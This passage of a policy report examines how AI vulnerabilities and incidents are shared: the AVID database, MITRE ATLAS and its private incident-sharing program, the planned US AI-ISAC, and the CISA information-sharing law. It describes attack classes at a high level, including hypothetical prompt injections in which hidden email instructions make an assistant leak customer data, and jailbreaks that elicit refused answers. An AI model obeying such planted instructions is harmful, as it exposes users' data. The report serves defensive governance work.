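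About 36 reports, or roughly 5 percent, look like outside submissions. Majumdar describes 31 of them as crowdsourced from the security firms Wiz and Mindgard and from The Browser Company. The other five are three early complaints about ChatGPT and two reports from January 2025. The true number may be lower, because AVID's team could have written some of the companies' entries from findings the companies had already published.

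Most of the vulnerability records also came from other sources. Judging by their titles, about 33 of the 39 came from MITRE ATLAS or the AI Incident Database.

### Who uses it

The best evidence that people use AVID comes from other security tools. VulnCheck, a firm that supplies vulnerability data, had added an AVID index to its service by December 2025, so its customers can find AVID's records alongside others they already search (VulnCheck, *AI Vulnerability Database*, 2025).

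Giskard, a program for testing AI models, also uses the taxonomy. Its scan reports show the relevant AVID categories by default, according to Giskard's *AVID*. Dora and Majumdar explain in *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan* that users can also export their results as AVID reports. In July 2023, AVID announced a similar integration with Garak, meant to let one tester's findings help others protect their models.

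These connections show that AVID is available, but not how often anyone relies on it. The OECD's catalog has a space for people to describe how they have used AVID, and nobody had filled it in. That is weak evidence that AVID is little used, since busy users rarely submit such descriptions.

There seems to be no public case of a developer changing a model because of an AVID entry. AVID's closest known link to a developer may be a report about Dia, The Browser Company's own browser. The report concerns an ordinary software flaw, a missing full-screen warning.

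NIST (2024) listed ARVA among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, along with companies such as Anthropic and Apple. Membership gave ARVA a chance to contribute to standards, but it doesn't mean that a US agency uses its database.

### Money and governance

ARVA described itself in 2023 as a grassroots effort with "no deep pockets". That year it received a Magic Grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, and the philanthropic group Omidyar Network funded its joint research with the institute Data & Society on AI testing. It also takes donations through the website Open Collective. ARVA promised to make all contributions public and to spend them on events, membership fees, and support for its researchers and engineers on particular projects.

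Little public information is available on ARVA's total income. ARVA doesn't seem to have a full tax return in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of US nonprofits' filings. According to the database's page on a different nonprofit, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, it leaves out small organizations that file only Form 990-N, a short electronic notice generally used by those that take in $50,000 a year or less. An income that low would fit what ARVA says about itself, but a missing return doesn't prove it.

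AVID's website lists six leaders and describes the wider community as volunteers. In 2023 ARVA's board included the AI researcher Kush Varshney and Rumman Chowdhury, who has since warned that FLARE-AI could bring a flood of reports. It isn't clear how ARVA chooses its directors or whether it has any paid staff.

Several leaders had day jobs in the industry that AVID covers. At the end of 2023, Nathan Butters worked on AI products at Salesforce, and Majumdar was head of AI at Vijil, a startup he had co-founded. Such jobs could tempt them to treat their employers leniently. AVID's 2026 reports offer some reassurance, because they include a way to bypass Vijil's own filter for malicious prompts.

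### Can an open record make anyone act?

AVID's maintainers argue that developers release AI models with very little structured, reproducible information about the risks. Before building a product on a free language model, a team could look up the model's known problems in AVID, such as its scores on bias tests. This doesn't require any company's cooperation. AVID also covers accidental failures, which MITRE ATLAS leaves out, and includes model-specific details that the AI Incident Database often lacks.

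The case for AVID's breadth is fairly strong. CERT/CC wouldn't take a report of a model bias that nobody could exploit, whereas AVID still publishes bias tests. But its 2026 reports include only seven of these, compared with 511 garak scans. Bieringer and colleagues' complaint that databases fill up with well-known weaknesses applies well to those scans. In AVID's defense, running the same tests on several models lets people compare them, and a buyer might care that a model passed.

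An AVID entry doesn't compel anyone to act. The jailbreak record lists models from nine developers, all of whom could ignore it. A CVE identifier doesn't force a company to fix anything either, but security teams track these identifiers, and customers notice when a product has a listed vulnerability that hasn't been fixed. AVID would have similar influence only if buyers, insurers or regulators routinely checked it. VulnCheck's index is a small step toward that.

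AVID clearly does two of the five jobs a shared body can do. It accepts reports and keeps a public record. It also does some validation by reviewing and grading reports, but a grade describes the evidence and doesn't confirm the flaw. It gives users little advice on protecting themselves.

AVID routes almost no information to developers. Majumdar wants it to reach development teams around the world, but at present a developer has to search the database or write a program to monitor it. The submission process AVID describes also includes no embargo, so someone who finds an unpublished jailbreak has reason to report it elsewhere first. If they submit it to AVID before telling the developers, the developers may learn of it at the same time as anyone who wants to use it.

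## MITRE ATLAS and its AI incident sharing program

Many of AVID's early vulnerability records came from MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalog of the methods people use to attack AI systems. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains it, also runs a program for organizations to share AI incidents privately. The catalog has grown quickly, but there is little public evidence that anyone uses the sharing program.

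### Goals, means, defenses and cases

MITRE modeled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and the MITRE center that sponsors much of its work, CISA promotes ATT&CK and the FBI uses it in warnings about attackers.

ATLAS has four kinds of entry. A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data. A *technique* is a way to reach that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. A *mitigation* is a practice or type of tool that can stop a technique from working, such as logging who queries a model. A *case study* describes one attack and labels each step with a tactic and a technique.

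MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, because someone who breaks into a company's network to reach an AI model behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers everything from using a public product to knowing a model's internals, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack for a particular model.

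A technique can serve more than one goal. For example, jailbreaking a language model falls under both defense evasion and privilege escalation (gaining permissions the attacker shouldn't have).

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity grade based on the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A security team with limited time could start with the realized techniques. The grade doesn't show whether any particular model is vulnerable.

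### Growth since 2020

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors started the project in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS the next year, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. The table shows how it has grown since then.

| | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
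| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 70 | 35 | 57 |

The first row comes from the release notes of MITRE (2021) and the second from MITRE's 2025 updates. For mid-2026, MITRE's data file confirms the number of tactics. The technique and case study figures are CyberDefenders' counts for the May release, and the number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, a security training organization. ATT&CK is still much larger. Its section on business computer systems had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

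The number of tactics fell and then rose again, apparently because MITRE dropped lateral movement (an intruder's movement from one system to another) and restored it in October 2025. Many of the other recent additions concern generative AI. MITRE worked with Microsoft on this area in 2023, and most of the techniques it added in September 2025 involve AI agents.

These numbers are a poor guide to whether attacks on AI are becoming more common. MITRE used to make two major updates a year and now publishes a release every month, with more companies contributing, so the catalog would grow even if attackers did nothing new.

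### How MITRE maps a case

A 2020 exercise at Microsoft shows how the labels fit together. The company's own testers set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform. They combined conventional methods, such as finding a valid account, with attacks on the machine-learning model. The table gives the last four of the case study's eight steps as they appear in Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of MITRE's entry.

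| Step | Tactic | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Prepared misleading inputs offline |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Reached the target model through an exposed API |
| 7 | AI Attack Staging | Checked that the inputs worked on the live system |
| 8 | Impact | Used the inputs to achieve their goal |

A company with a similar service can check which steps it would have noticed. Its logs might show steps 6, 7 and 8, but not step 5, which took place on the testers' own machines.

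Fooling the model was the final goal in this exercise, but in another case study it was how the attackers gained access. Two people in China fooled the facial recognition system of Shanghai's tax office, sent out invoices for a fake company and collected $77 million. ATLAS lists evading a model under both initial access and impact, so the same technique covers both attacks.

MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the first 17 by number, 12 are exercises and 5 are incidents, so the total of 57 case studies is not a count of real attacks. One of the five incidents is debatable. An outside researcher found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left its private code open to anyone who registered an account, but MITRE's entry doesn't mention any criminal who took advantage of this.

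MITRE relies on contributors for much of its information. The first case study, about a malware detector from Palo Alto Networks, refers to the company's researchers as "we". Companies that contribute case studies know the details best, but they also decide which of their failures to write up.

### A technique is not a flaw report

An ATLAS technique describes a class of attack. Its entry gives a description, a maturity grade and the kinds of AI the technique applies to, but has no field for the affected model, the version or the developer's response. The entry therefore can't serve as a record of a flaw in a particular model.

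Jailbreaks show how broad these classes are. MITRE has a single entry for jailbreaking language models, with no sub-techniques. It would cover both jailbreaks that CERT/CC handled in 2025 and probably all 66 jailbreak tests that AVID imported from 0DIN. A developer that needs the specific prompt won't find it in the ATLAS entry.

Attacks on Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers, show how ATLAS differs from the CVE list, which MITRE runs for CISA. Ray's default settings let outsiders run jobs without authorization, and that flaw has a CVE identifier. ATLAS records the attacks that exploited it as a case study called ShadowRay and lists the attackers' methods as techniques.

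*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that exploited a disputed flaw in Ray. Ray's developers fixed several other flaws in late 2023, but people disagreed over whether this one was a flaw or a feature, and security scans left it out. Attackers exploited it for seven months, stealing data and using other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. The hijacked machines and computing time cost an estimated total of almost $1 billion. The case study can help other Ray users understand the risk, but MITRE added it only after those seven months.

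Publishing an ATLAS entry doesn't notify anyone, so companies have to read the new releases and work out whether an entry concerns them. Some case studies mention a private disclosure. In one, a tester told the developers of MathGPT, an application that solves math problems, how he had obtained its secret key for using GPT-3, and they replaced the key. But he contacted them himself, and the case study came later.

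It is hard to measure how quickly MITRE adds cases because the dates in its data file can be wrong. The file dates the entry for an attack on PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, to February 2022, ten months before the attack took place. Adding up the cases in different databases is also misleading because the same event can be counted more than once. MITRE's entry for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, links to records of the same event in AVID and the AI Incident Database.

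Still, a shared vocabulary is useful because two companies that label their incidents with the same technique can see that they have a similar problem without comparing the exact prompts. ATLAS also gives testers a list of attacks to try and defenders a list of defenses to check.

### The AI Incident Sharing program

On October 2, 2024, MITRE (2024) announced AI Incident Sharing, a program it developed with more than 15 companies. The program accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks, so it is broader than the ATLAS catalog. MITRE compares it to the CVE list and to ASIAS, a database of aviation safety information. ASIAS is probably the closer comparison, because the CVE list is public and the program's reports are not.

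Suppose a bank finds that hidden instructions in an email have made its AI assistant send customer data to a stranger. The bank can report the incident through a form on MITRE's website, which is open to anyone. The form has 53 fields, the most in the *FLARE-AI* survey, but Liaghati said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* that MITRE had deliberately limited the number of required ones. MITRE asks for details such as the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the bank detected the incident.

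MITRE receives the report under a data sharing agreement and stores it in a protected database. It can then remove identifying details and pass the report to a group of trusted contributors. In return, MITRE considers the bank for membership in that group.

The reports use a format built on STIX 2.1, a standard that lets different organizations' software exchange information about threats. A STIX file, called a bundle, contains objects such as the attacker, the method and the victim, along with the links between them. MITRE publishes ATLAS in the same format, so a program could connect the bank's report to the matching technique. Many security teams already have software that reads STIX, which should make the reports easier to use.

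#### What anonymity leaves out

Liaghati says that anonymization lets organizations share incidents without worrying about their reputations. A bank that reports an incident still isn't anonymous to MITRE, and hiding its identity from everyone else may be difficult. Other companies need to know which model and software were involved, but if only one bank uses that combination, those details identify it. A large enough incident, such as a $77 million fraud against a tax office, would be recognizable from the news whatever details MITRE removed.

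MITRE could remove the model's name as well, but then nobody could tell whether their own systems were at risk. It doesn't appear to have published rules on what it removes or said whether recipients can learn the affected model's name.

#### Who receives the reports

The biggest problem for transferable flaws is that the developer of the bank's AI model may not belong to the trusted group. MITRE's published account of the process has no step for contacting that developer, or others whose models might have the same flaw, so the bank would have to contact them itself.

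MITRE seems to have designed the program mainly for organizations that use AI, since its launch partners included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Verizon and several security firms. Of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak notice, only Microsoft was a launch partner. The others may have since joined the trusted group, but MITRE doesn't seem to publish a member list.

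Offering membership in return for information gives companies a reason to share, but it makes joining harder for a company that hasn't had an incident and wants to prevent one. Liaghati and Baker invited organizations to submit successful tests as well as real incidents, which might give such a company another way to join.

### What the 2025 program delivered

AI Incident Sharing came out of a larger project called Secure AI, which began in June 2024. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists four aims for the next phase. The table compares them with the results that *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported when the phase ended.

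| Aim for 2025 | Result reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS | More than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies |
| Speed up incident sharing | A process for investigating major incidents quickly, but no figures on incidents shared |
| Produce vulnerability reports that others can verify | None mentioned |
| Help defenders simulate attacks | Guidance and early code, with a public release planned |

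The project clearly met its first aim, and the reported additions are consistent with the growth in ATLAS between September 2025 and mid-2026. The project also added a filter for the maturity grades and made it easier for outsiders to propose changes.

The new investigation process produced its first report in February 2026, on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks without constant human oversight. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped several incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If several routes of attack depend on the same technique, blocking it could stop all of them. This advice is useful and publicly available, but Sundar doesn't say whether any of the incidents came from private submissions, so the account isn't evidence that the sharing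 program works.

MITRE doesn't appear to have published how many incidents organizations have submitted or how many it has shared. The closest figure is from December 2024, when Liaghati and Baker said that more than 150 organizations were engaged in ATLAS. That figure covers use of the catalog and its tools, which doesn't require reporting an incident. At the time, they were still looking for people to test the submission system, and they labeled their picture of a dashboard for incident trends "notional".

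MITRE could publish the total number of incident reports without identifying anyone, so confidentiality is not a good reason to withhold it. The simplest explanation may be that the number is small, since companies have little to gain from describing their own failures and some may not recognize an incident as an AI problem. But MITRE could also be handling more reports than outsiders realize.

Incident sharing has since become less prominent in MITRE's plans. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) lists three aims for Secure AI in 2026: expanding ATLAS, building security tools based on it, and identifying attackers' use of AI. He still mentions the rapid exchange of threat information, but only as part of the general approach. MITRE may be continuing the sharing program as a routine service, or it may have shifted its focus to other work.

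### Sponsors and control

MITRE runs several federally funded research centers, the same kind of institution as CERT/CC's parent, the SEI. But the Secure AI project belongs to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded nonprofit research program. The center's members are companies and other non-governmental organizations with advanced security teams, which contribute support and expertise. The center publishes its results for everyone.

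Sixteen organizations supported the first phase of Secure AI, and Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 for supporting the second. Only ten are on both lists. The second list no longer includes FS-ISAC, through which financial companies exchange threat information, or HiddenLayer, an AI security company. MITRE hasn't explained the changes, and it isn't clear how much each sponsor pays.

In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) describes itself as "uniquely positioned" between government, industry and academia to handle reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The claim has some merit, since MITRE doesn't compete with AI developers and has long experience with other organizations' sensitive information. It also publishes material that embarrasses its sponsors. The ATLAS catalog includes Microsoft's Tay chatbot, even though Microsoft helped create ATLAS and supports Secure AI.

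The sponsors could still influence what MITRE works on. AttackIQ sells simulated attacks and CrowdStrike sells protection against real ones, so both benefit when customers treat ATLAS as a standard. Banks and hospitals want to protect the AI systems they use. These interests don't make the entries inaccurate, but they may help explain why Secure AI has produced so many techniques and tools but no visible way to warn several AI developers about the same flaw. Microsoft, which calls ATLAS a "de facto Rosetta Stone" in the fact sheet, is also a collaborator.

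MITRE's government work could discourage some companies from reporting incidents. A bank might worry that a report would reach its regulators, particularly if the incident had exposed customers' data. The data sharing agreement may rule this out, but its terms don't seem to be public. Other companies may trust MITRE because of its long record of working with the government.

Outsiders have little formal control over ATLAS. MITRE decides what goes into the catalog and who may receive incident reports. MITRE created an independent advisory council for ATT&CK in February 2026, but the council has no power to govern the program (MITRE, 2026). ATLAS doesn't appear to have its own council.

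How sponsors fund the work may matter more than any bias. A one-year research project suits a new set of techniques, which remain useful after the project ends. But an incident sharing service needs people to read reports, remove identifying details and send warnings for as long as it operates, and MITRE hasn't named a source of long-term funding for that.

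## The planned US AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) usually charges its members fees to pay for the staff who read reports and send out warnings. In July 2025 the White House called for an ISAC devoted to AI, or AI-ISAC. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has opened.

### How an ISAC works

The idea dates from May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Private companies own most of this infrastructure, so the directive required officials to encourage them to set up a center that would gather, analyze and share information about threats. The companies would decide how to design it. The directive called for one center, but industries preferred their own. Financial firms opened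 the first in 1999, and sectors such as water, health care and information technology followed.

Most ISACs charge annual fees, and larger members usually pay more. The fees pay for analysts, secure communication and meetings. A few ISACs have also relied on government money, notably MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments.

Suppose a water utility's AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends passwords to a stranger. The utility reports the incident to its ISAC, where an analyst removes the utility's name, looks for similar reports and writes an alert explaining what other utilities should check. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) is an example of a routine notice. It summarizes government news, adds an analyst's warning about missing legal protections and links to further reading.

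That notice is labeled "TLP:CLEAR". The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that indicate how widely recipients may share information.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organization, and its clients, who need to know |
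| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

These labels make it easier for companies to be candid, but they could keep news of an AI flaw from the one company able to fix it. If the analyst marks the utility's alert TLP:AMBER, another utility may forward it to its own clients, but it would need the source's permission to send it to the AI model's developer, which is a supplier. The analyst could avoid this problem by remembering to ask the first utility at the start whether the ISAC may contact the developer.

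### What the Action Plan asked for

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge of setting up the AI-ISAC. DHS was to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to the plan, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the center is meant to help critical infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence".

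An "AI-security threat" could mean an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses one. A hospital would want to hear about both, but they call for different responses. If criminals use a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails, the hospital needs to train its staff and filter its mail. If hidden instructions can take over the hospital's own AI assistant, the assistant's developer needs to know too.

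People have read the phrase both ways. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help with phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* described a channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports "tied to AI systems". But IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, took the proposal to be about "AI-driven threats", in which attackers use AI as a tool, in its response *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

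The plan probably covers both attacks on infrastructure and flaws in AI models, with attacks on infrastructure as the main concern. It lists the AI-ISAC under infrastructure cybersecurity. Under a separate item, federal agencies would share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with companies through existing channels. Combining the two items would have made sense if the White House had wanted the AI-ISAC to be the main office for flaws in models. Nothing in the sentence about the AI-ISAC suggests that the center would accept a report of bias in a hiring model.

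The plan doesn't specify who the members would be either. It names infrastructure sectors, which suggests banks, hospitals and utilities, and it doesn't mention model developers. But Cybersecurity Dive describes the project as a center for the AI industry, in which AI companies would exchange information and brief the government. ISAC members usually come from one sector, but this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, so that rule doesn't determine who could join.

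For a transferable flaw, membership matters more than almost any other design choice. A center of hospitals and banks could warn its members about a jailbreak, but it would still need a way to reach each developer. A center of American developers could reach most of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 notice, but perhaps not Mistral AI, which is French, or DeepSeek, which is Chinese and which DHS seems unlikely to invite.

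### The record from January 2025 to December 2026

The government has taken several steps toward sharing information about AI threats, but none of them created the AI-ISAC.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CISA releases a playbook on AI security | A voluntary procedure for sharing |
| July 2025 | The Action Plan calls for an AI-ISAC | An assignment for three offices |
| February 2026 | A CISA official describes a draft memo | No decision and no timeline |
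| July 2026 | DHS sets up ANCHOR-CI | A system of advisory councils |
| October 2026 | President Trump announces an AI task force | Subcommittees, one of them on incident reporting |
| November 2026 | The task force discusses reporting | No new rule or legal protection |

#### The JCDC playbook

Six months before the Action Plan, CISA released the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is the agency's partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply, and what CISA does when it receives a report.

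The playbook is clearer about flaws in AI systems than the Action Plan's sentence about the AI-ISAC, so a company with a flaw to report in 2025 already had a government procedure to follow. But the procedure is voluntary, and CISA says only that it can help "if adopted". There seems to be no public count of the AI reports that partners have sent.

#### The memo

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the fullest public account of the AI-ISAC so far. According to Nextgov, he told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options was moving through the government and that he knew of no timeline. Officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership.

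That balance is difficult because companies normally run their own ISACs, and the 1998 directive left the design to them, whereas DHS would lead this one. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reports that Andersen particularly wanted to avoid a government body running parallel to industry's efforts. Duplication was a real risk, since several AI companies already exchange information through their own association.

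The memo doesn't appear to have led to any public decision. If the government has since abandoned the AI-ISAC, it hasn't announced that either.

#### ANCHOR-CI

DHS did create another sharing body in July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had let companies and officials discuss threats in private for nearly two decades before DHS abolished it in March 2025.

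ANCHOR-CI has four kinds of council, which cover a single sector, several sectors, an industry that serves many sectors, or a region. According to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, the industry councils could suit cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms, which did not fit neatly into the old system. AI developers seem to fit that description. However, CISA would have to approve any council for them and its members, and the founding notice omits many of the governance and membership rules in CIPAC's charter.

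Even with a council of AI developers, ANCHOR-CI wouldn't be an ISAC. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the DHS notice, which says the councils would review threats, discuss potential vulnerabilities and form recommendations. A council could recommend that developers warn each other about jailbreaks, but it wouldn't necessarily have an analyst on duty to pass on a jailbreak reported outside working hours.

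Accounts differ on how well the new system protects companies that speak openly. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes security officials from the health and water ISACs who are worried about that. They may be describing different protections. The DHS notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its councils can meet in private, but that doesn't stop a customer from suing a company over a flaw it has admitted to.

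Companies seem to care about legal protections for sharing information. FDD notes that after CIPAC ended, the oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored those protections. ANCHOR-CI runs for only two years at a time, though DHS can renew it indefinitely.

#### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force on the security risks of AI, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for the technology. It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI firms and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Its absence is odd because CISA belongs to the department that was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC and already runs the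 government's main channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

The task force has three subcommittees, on infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), summarizing a Reuters story, says members met on November 12 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for AI developers, including how developers should report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

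Those standards could do more to address transferable flaws than the talks with banks, because they concern the companies that make the models. So far they are only under discussion. The task force could decide who should report what, but it would still need an office to receive the reports and send them on.

CISA might struggle to provide that office. When Andersen described the memo in February, the agency was also trying to rebuild its depleted staff. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies exchange intelligence. He had seen fewer alerts from CISA over the previous year and attributed this to lower "staffing and dollars". *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's new plan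 mentions AI only briefly.

### A new center, the existing ones or a fusion center

IT-ISAC does not think the government should build an AI-ISAC. It calls AI "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal" and points out that phishing and custom malware don't have their own ISACs. It thinks an ISAC's job is to look at all the threats to its members and rank them. Water utilities and banks face different versions of the same attack, and their own ISACs know how to tailor the advice. IT-ISAC says it already has dedicated forums for AI threats and that nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows with existing ISACs.

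IT-ISAC has a stake in this, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention, but the argument is still a good one for attacks that use AI. A water utility that receives an AI-written phishing email needs advice from people who understand water utilities. Existing ISACs can also create specialist groups for new subjects. Visner (2026), testifying to Congress for the Space ISAC, mentions one that works on security between the Earth and the Moon.

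The argument is much weaker for flaws in AI models. Criminals use phishing against everyone, and no company can issue a fix for it, whereas a jailbreak affects products from particular companies, which can at least make it less effective. If a bank, a hospital and a utility each report the same weakness to a different ISAC, someone has to notice that all three use the same model and then contact its developer. The ISACs could do this through their national council, which they use to share information with one another, but IT-ISAC doesn't explain how they would reach the developers of other models that have the same weakness.

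Supporters of a dedicated center argue that AI security affects every sector, so no sector's ISAC is the obvious place for it. Andersen gave a more practical reason, saying the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But he also worried about duplicating what companies had already built, so CISA shares part of IT-ISAC's objection.

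Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes a different kind of center, an AI threat fusion center. A fusion center is generally an office where analysts from several organizations combine their intelligence. Hersman starts from a dispute over a jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the reason was a narrow jailbreak that didn't work universally, and it restored access at the end of the month after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts.

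A body that could test a jailbreak and tell both sides how far it reached might have settled part of that dispute sooner. But both sides would have had to trust it, and Hersman herself describes trust between the government and AI companies as low. A developer that has just had to withdraw a model over a jailbreak may hesitate to report the next one to an office the government helps run.

Hersman's other reason is secrecy. AI companies can see how people try to misuse their models, while intelligence agencies know which foreign states or groups are trying to acquire dangerous capabilities, and much of that knowledge is classified. She also thinks bodies built around cyberattacks won't be much help with biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials already have ways to share information about them, but biological attacks are rare, and the government and AI developers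 have no comparable arrangement. Other policy groups have made related proposals, including a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

This is a strong argument for a confidential channel between intelligence agencies and a few large developers, but a weaker one for handling ordinary jailbreaks the same way. A student who finds a jailbreak, or a startup that has built a product on Llama, probably has no security clearance. If analysts combined jailbreak reports with secret intelligence, they might be unable to share what they learned with the student or the startup. An office that handled state threats could work alongside an ISAC or a coordinator like CERT/CC, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

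### The law that protects sharing

Any of these bodies would have to persuade companies to describe problems that could embarrass them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law meant to make that safer. It covers exchanges between companies as well as reports to the government. (The Act and the agency have the same initials, CISA, and one senator has accused another of confusing them.)

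The Act protects two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* describes a threat or a weakness, such as the address an attack came from or the method it used. A *defensive measure* is something that detects or blocks an attack, such as a filter. A company that shares either one under the Act's rules gets three main protections:

- **Liability:** people can't successfully sue the company for having shared the information.
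- **Antitrust:** competitors can exchange the information for cybersecurity purposes without breaking competition law.
- **Public records:** the government can't release it in response to a freedom-of-information request.

The antitrust protection may matter most for transferable flaws, because the companies that need to share information about them are competitors. Without this protection, a lawyer might worry about how it would look if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic met regularly to discuss attacks on AI assistants. The Act also limits how regulators may use what companies share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). This could reassure a bank that has to report an incident involving its own AI system.

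The Act can make it safer for Google to warn a competitor, but sharing is voluntary, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a company has no duty to act on what it receives.

#### Two lapses and a new deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Short extensions carried the Act to the end of September 2026 and then to December 11. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that House members introduced a spending bill on December 8 that would extend the Act again and keep the government open until March 19, 2027. Unless Congress passes that bill or another extension by December 11, the Act will lapse for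 a third time.

Both parties and the Trump administration support a long renewal of the information sharing law. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill includes one. The odds may improve in 2027, when Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to take over the committee.

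It isn't clear how much the lapses have hurt information sharing. The business groups argue that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, but Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He runs a sharing organization and wants the Act renewed, so he has little reason to play down the damage. He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That would be a particular problem for an AI-ISAC, which would need companies to sign up for the first time.

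#### Would a jailbreak report qualify?

The Act, which Congress wrote years before chatbots became popular, may not cover jailbreaks. A cyber threat indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. A jailbreak may leave the developer's computers and data untouched. The chatbot works normally, except that it gives an answer it was supposed to refuse.

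The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes any action that *solely* violates a consumer's terms of service. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a violent story has probably violated only the developer's terms.

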